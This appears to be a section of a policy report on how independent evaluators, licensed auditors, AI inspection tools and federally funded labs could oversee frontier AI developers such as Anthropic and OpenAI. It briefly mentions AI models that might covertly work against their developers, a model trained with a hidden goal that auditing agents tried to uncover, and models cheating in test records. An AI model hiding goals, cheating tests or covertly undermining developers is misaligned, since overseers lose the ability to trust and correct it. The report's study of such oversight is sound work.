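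In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

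METR had been working at Anthropic since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

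The redaction terms for that assessment were broader than the ones Anthropic announced. According to METR, the company could redact any non-public information, and did so heavily. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the basis for its conclusions. METR could at least publish its overall view of the risk and a table of the evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

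METR has also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would probably not have published that.

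Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, because METR acknowledges strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

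Companies can also be selective about who tests their models. On 9 September Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. Private evaluators add to public testing if a company accepts both, but if it accepts only private ones, no body that answers to ministers tests its models.

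### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own terms in full.

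| Assessor | Scope | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a further test of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI may request redactions |
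| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published later |

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI begins in early December. Its staff will see at least one internal-only model, the kind that worries Apollo most, but can report to the public only on released models. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, outside the company's management, will get the full report. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

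Transluce says this is not the "employee-like" access that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

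Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. By 4 December Apollo was criticising the terms as too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could say this because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work, which a public inspector with legal powers would not have needed to do.

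OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But two months earlier, AI Evaluator Forum had published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They call for full editorial control for evaluators, payment that does not depend on findings, several evaluator organisations at each company, and openness about the terms of access. Transluce will also report its working conditions against a standard the forum has written. A company could have adopted the letter's conditions in September, so a shortage of standards explains little of the gap between Altman's promise and the pilots.

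### How many evaluators the work needs

The published assessments give a rough idea of the workforce needed. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Apollo's pilot will take about 100 person-weeks if all six people work on it full-time for four months. The four-limits example uses an invented figure of 48 person-weeks per model, which lies between the two.

If a law required an independent evaluation of each of five leading developers every four months, evaluators would have to complete 15 a year. At METR's rate this would take about 400 person-weeks, or nine people working 44 weeks a year. At Apollo's rate it would take 1,500 person-weeks, or 34 people. But each of these studies covered only one kind of risk. Covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation as well, at the same depth, would take about four times as many people, or 36 to 136. UK AISI reports fewer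 than 136 technical staff, though each of the developers employs far more people than that.

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that people who want independent AI audits worry about staffing them. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Private evaluators can pay more than the civil service and hire faster, but they recruit from the same few people as the AI Office, UK AISI and the AI companies. They therefore ease the shortage caused by pay rules but not the shortage of specialists.

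A small profession also struggles to look independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. Some White House officials still consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Accountants solved this problem with strict conflict-of-interest rules, but there are enough accountants to replace those who must step aside.

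### Licensed private auditors

Embedded evaluators can work only where a company invites them. Some legal scholars and legislators would instead write private checks into law. In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

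*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A private body authorised by the government would check that developers who opted in met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue those developers for damages when a customer misused their models. Ball argues that traditional regulation is unlikely to adapt fast enough, and that a single central regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He would rather let several bodies try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He also prefers to oversee companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly.

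Private bodies could hire people whom the government cannot, because public pay scales do not bind them. But a company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, though to apply them the government must be able to tell a good private regulator from a lax one, which requires the valid tests it now lacks. A mistake would also do more harm under Ball's scheme than under ordinary auditing. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty somebody's bank account, the victim could not sue the developer, even if the certificate was worthless.

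American legislators have begun moving towards licensed auditors, which they call independent verification organisations. Irwin reports that Illinois passed the first such law in July 2026, though the auditors it covers only check whether companies keep their own promises. A Massachusetts bill would go much further, requiring yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask". Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that her federal bill would have the government do some of the work until there were enough private organisations.

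An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have moved CAISSI out of NIST and had it license and oversee auditors, according to Transformer. Developers would have had to retain a licensed auditor but could have ignored its recommendations, so audits would have produced information but left decisions to the companies.

How auditors are chosen and paid may matter more than who licenses them. Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat before their experiment with extra inspections. The state required polluting plants to choose and pay their own private auditors, many of whom reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke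 the limit, and their plants cut their pollution. Legislators could copy all three changes without hiring many officials. The repeat measurements would be the hardest to apply to AI, since two careful laboratories can still get different results from the same model.

### Boeing's engineers as inspectors

American aviation is the best-known test of handing a regulator's work to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let company engineers check designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing managed its own engineers in this role, under FAA supervision. By the time of the 737 MAX, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

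The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA specialists responsible for the system never received a full account of the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

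Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure. So the delegates had the skill to find the fault, but some worked under managers with a deadline to meet.

The FAA relied on delegates partly because it was short of staff and partly because Congress wanted it to. After the crashes, its acting head told the Senate that replacing the delegates would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But a law Congress passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, had pushed the FAA to make fuller use of delegation. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules, requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates and forbidding companies to interfere with them. It kept the system, which had helped to certify many safe aircraft.

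Private AI evaluators, unlike Boeing's delegates, do not work for the developer, but the information problem is similar. FAA specialists judged an early version of MCAS, and a tester who sees a model before its last round of training may also be judging an early version. Embedded evaluators could catch later changes if their access continued until release, which neither a six-week nor a four-month pilot guarantees. The FAA also had only a few dozen people to oversee 1,500 delegates. CAISI, which is no bigger, would have to oversee private auditors in addition to its present work.

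### AI tools for inspectors

Software can help a regulator find more violations with the inspectors it already has. The machine-learning study of American workplaces found large gains from choosing targets better, and research on water regulation suggests the same. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) trained a model on past inspections under the US Clean Water Act to predict which facilities would fail. Sending inspectors where the model predicted failures could have found about seven times as many violations. If every facility kept some chance of a visit and states kept their own inspection budgets, the figure fell to about twice as many. These estimates come from past records rather than field trials, and companies might behave differently once they knew how the regulator chose which facilities to inspect.

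For frontier AI, regulators have more use for tools that read documents and test records, or that probe a model directly. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers built agents to probe models and tried them on one trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of its attempts, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In an earlier exercise, three out of four teams of human researchers had found it. Agents built on newer models would probably do better, and an agent can run all night for a small fraction of a researcher's salary.

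The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. The agency quoted a reviewer who said Elsa had helped finish a task in six minutes instead of two or three days. The next month, CNN reported that employees said Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Neither account included an error rate, so readers could not tell from them whether Elsa saved more time than staff spent checking its work.

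Any such tool needs validation too, which is hard for a regulator short of evaluators. Validation can mean planting known faults in models and counting how many the tool finds, as Anthropic's researchers did, but the count goes out of date when either the tool or the models change. The tool may also share a blind spot with the model under test, particularly if the same company trained both. For these reasons AI tools look most useful where a person can quickly confirm what they find. For example, a tool that points to the line in a test record where a model cheated saves hours of reading. But when a tool reports no cheating, the inspector doesn't know how much it missed, so it cannot yet replace the people who read the records.

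### Laboratories outside the civil service pay rules

The remaining substitute would keep the work public but move it out of the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center for the Commerce Department. A university or nonprofit runs such a center under a long-term contract with a government agency and sets the staff's pay. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, is an example.

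The Federation wants to close a large pay gap. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers five times or more. If the cap is $195,200, the top-step salary in the estimate of CAISSI's costs, these multiples come to about $390,000 for a new PhD and nearly $1 million for a senior researcher. The Federation's model for a full-size laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or only about $186,000 per person, including buildings and equipment. Freedom from pay rules therefore helps only if Congress also provides more money per person than such centers usually get. The Federation expects some researchers to accept less in exchange for the freedom to publish, and notes that some have left companies for much lower university salaries.

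The laboratory would also take time to set up, as recent centers took about 18 months. The one that supports NIST on cybersecurity took about 17, from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. A smaller prototype, with dozens of researchers and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars, could start sooner. The Federation also notes that some past centers drifted from their original mission and that critics accused the Energy Department of micromanaging its laboratories. Before Commerce can create a center, it has to show that it has enough expertise to judge the center's work. A weak CAISI would make that harder, so the laboratory cannot fully replace CAISI.

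The government could avoid the wait by using centers that already exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests this for the classified cyber benchmarks that President Trump ordered in June. The order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, because they have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from the developers. They would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department sponsors them and also oversees the NSA, whose work they would be checking.
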